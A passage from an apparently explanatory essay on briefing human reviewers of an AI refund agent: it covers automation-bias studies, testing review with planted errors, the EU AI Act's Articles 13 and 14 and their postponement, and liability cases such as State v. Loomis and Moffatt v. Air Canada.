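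The list of routine checks has the most direct support. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did much better when they tested a risk specific to the task. Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they could see the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps. In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people often checked the arithmetic, or whether the screenshots matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Someone who checked only a refund's arithmetic would miss an earlier refund that the agent had ignored. All three checks in the briefing use the company's own records, so a mistake in the agent's summary cannot mislead the reviewer.

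The weak briefing would probably make reviewers check every refund about equally, or hardly check at all if they take 98% to mean that the agent is safe. Reviewers can't tell from its second sentence which invoices count as unusual, and one with an earlier refund may look ordinary. The sentence also gives reviewers who find an obvious mistake a reason to blame an unusual invoice and go on trusting the agent. The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' 2003 experiment may have excused their aid's mistakes in a similar way after learning why it might err. These predictions come from research on other tasks, so an employer should test them.

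### Testing the briefing with planted errors

Employers often assume that human review works but don't measure it. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for deciding which of an agent's cases to send to people. Lowering the method's assumed success rate for human review from 90% to 80% increased the average share of cases that needed review by 23 percentage points.

An employer can get the missing figure by planting errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four, so an employer should plant errors of different sizes. To test expert reviewers, *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) had language models plant 25 errors in each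 research paper and label each error as easy, medium or hard to find.

For the refund agent, a test could work like this:

1. Take refunds that auditors have confirmed to be right, and change some of them. For example, ignore an earlier refund, use the wrong fee rate or replace the bank account. Software must stop these payments even if a reviewer approves them.
2. Make half of the planted errors fit the pattern in the briefing and half not. This shows whether the list makes reviewers neglect errors that aren't on it.
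3. Give randomly chosen groups of reviewers no briefing, the weak one or the fuller one.
4. Record the share of right refunds and the share of wrong refunds that each group approves, to tell better judgement from mere strictness. Also record the time spent on each refund.
5. Repeat the test when the agent changes.

To detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, the test needs about 170 planted errors per group, and more if only a few people do the reviewing. If 2% of refunds contain a planted error, the same as the agent's own error rate, each group has to review about 8,500 refunds.

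The employer could plant errors in half of the refunds, as Hossain and colleagues did with their requests, and would then need only 340 refunds. But reviewers who see so many errors will probably become more alert than they normally are at work. *Looks Fine to Me* found a hint of this when people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the true difference may be smaller. A reasonable compromise would be to plant errors in about 5% of refunds over several weeks.

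Employers should tell reviewers that such tests take place, and use the results to judge the briefing and the workload before judging individuals. Otherwise reviewers will have a good reason to reject anything doubtful.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.

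Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in regulated products.

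According to the National Law Review, the first date covers AI used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that refunds fees to suppliers probably falls outside these areas, so neither article would require anyone to brief its reviewers. The CT tool would probably count as part of a medical device, so its maker would have until August 2028.

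Even where Article 13 applies, a reviewer may never see the provider's instructions, because they are addressed to the organisation that uses the system. The article does not require predictive values or error rates for each kind of case. A provider could argue that "98% accurate; may err on unusual invoices" states a level of accuracy and a circumstance that affects it, though the Act also requires the information to be complete and clear.

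The evidence supporting the duty to keep people aware of automation bias is weak. In the spacecraft simulation, a general warning was not enough for most of the students who had no other information.

### Reasonable care or a transfer of blame

It is reasonable to regard a briefing as a sign of care. An employer who knows that the agent often refunds invoices twice is clearly more careless if it doesn't tell its reviewers. A dated briefing also records what the employer knew and when, and it protects reviewers, who can show that they made the checks it specified.

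The opposing argument is that a briefing can make reviewers accountable for errors they had little chance of catching. *Looks Fine to Me* argues that a person who gives final approval isn't meaningfully responsible if they don't understand the work well enough to judge it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates an "illusion of accountability". The weak briefing especially suits an employer who wants to shift blame, because after almost any wrong payment the employer can point out that it had warned reviewers about unusual invoices.

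At least one court has treated a briefing as a safeguard. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, if the reports containing the scores also carry written cautions. These include warnings that the tool identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than particular individuals, and that nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* objected that the cautions did not convey how serious the problems were and were unlikely to change judges' decisions. The cautions resemble a briefing that explains why an aid errs without giving its error rate, so the objection fits the experimental evidence well.

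In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the argument that the customer could have found the right information elsewhere on the airline's website. Because that case concerned a customer and *Loomis* concerned a judge, neither settles whether briefing a reviewer protects the employer when that reviewer approves a wrong payment.

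The workload is probably better evidence of care than the wording of the briefing. Suppose a reviewer handles 300 refunds in an eight-hour day, and the software flags 18 of them. Spending 17 minutes on each flagged refund takes about five hours, which leaves 37 seconds for each of the others. That may just be enough for the three routine checks. At 600 refunds a day, with the same share flagged, the flagged ones alone would take more than ten hours. An employer who set that target could hardly blame the reviewer for skipping checks.

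Results from planted errors can support either side. They show that the employer checked whether review works. But if they show that reviewers miss 40% of wrong payments, and the employer still relies on a single reviewer for large ones, its own records will count against it. Some employers may avoid the test for that reason. A careful one would run it, then limit how much the agent can pay without a second approval.
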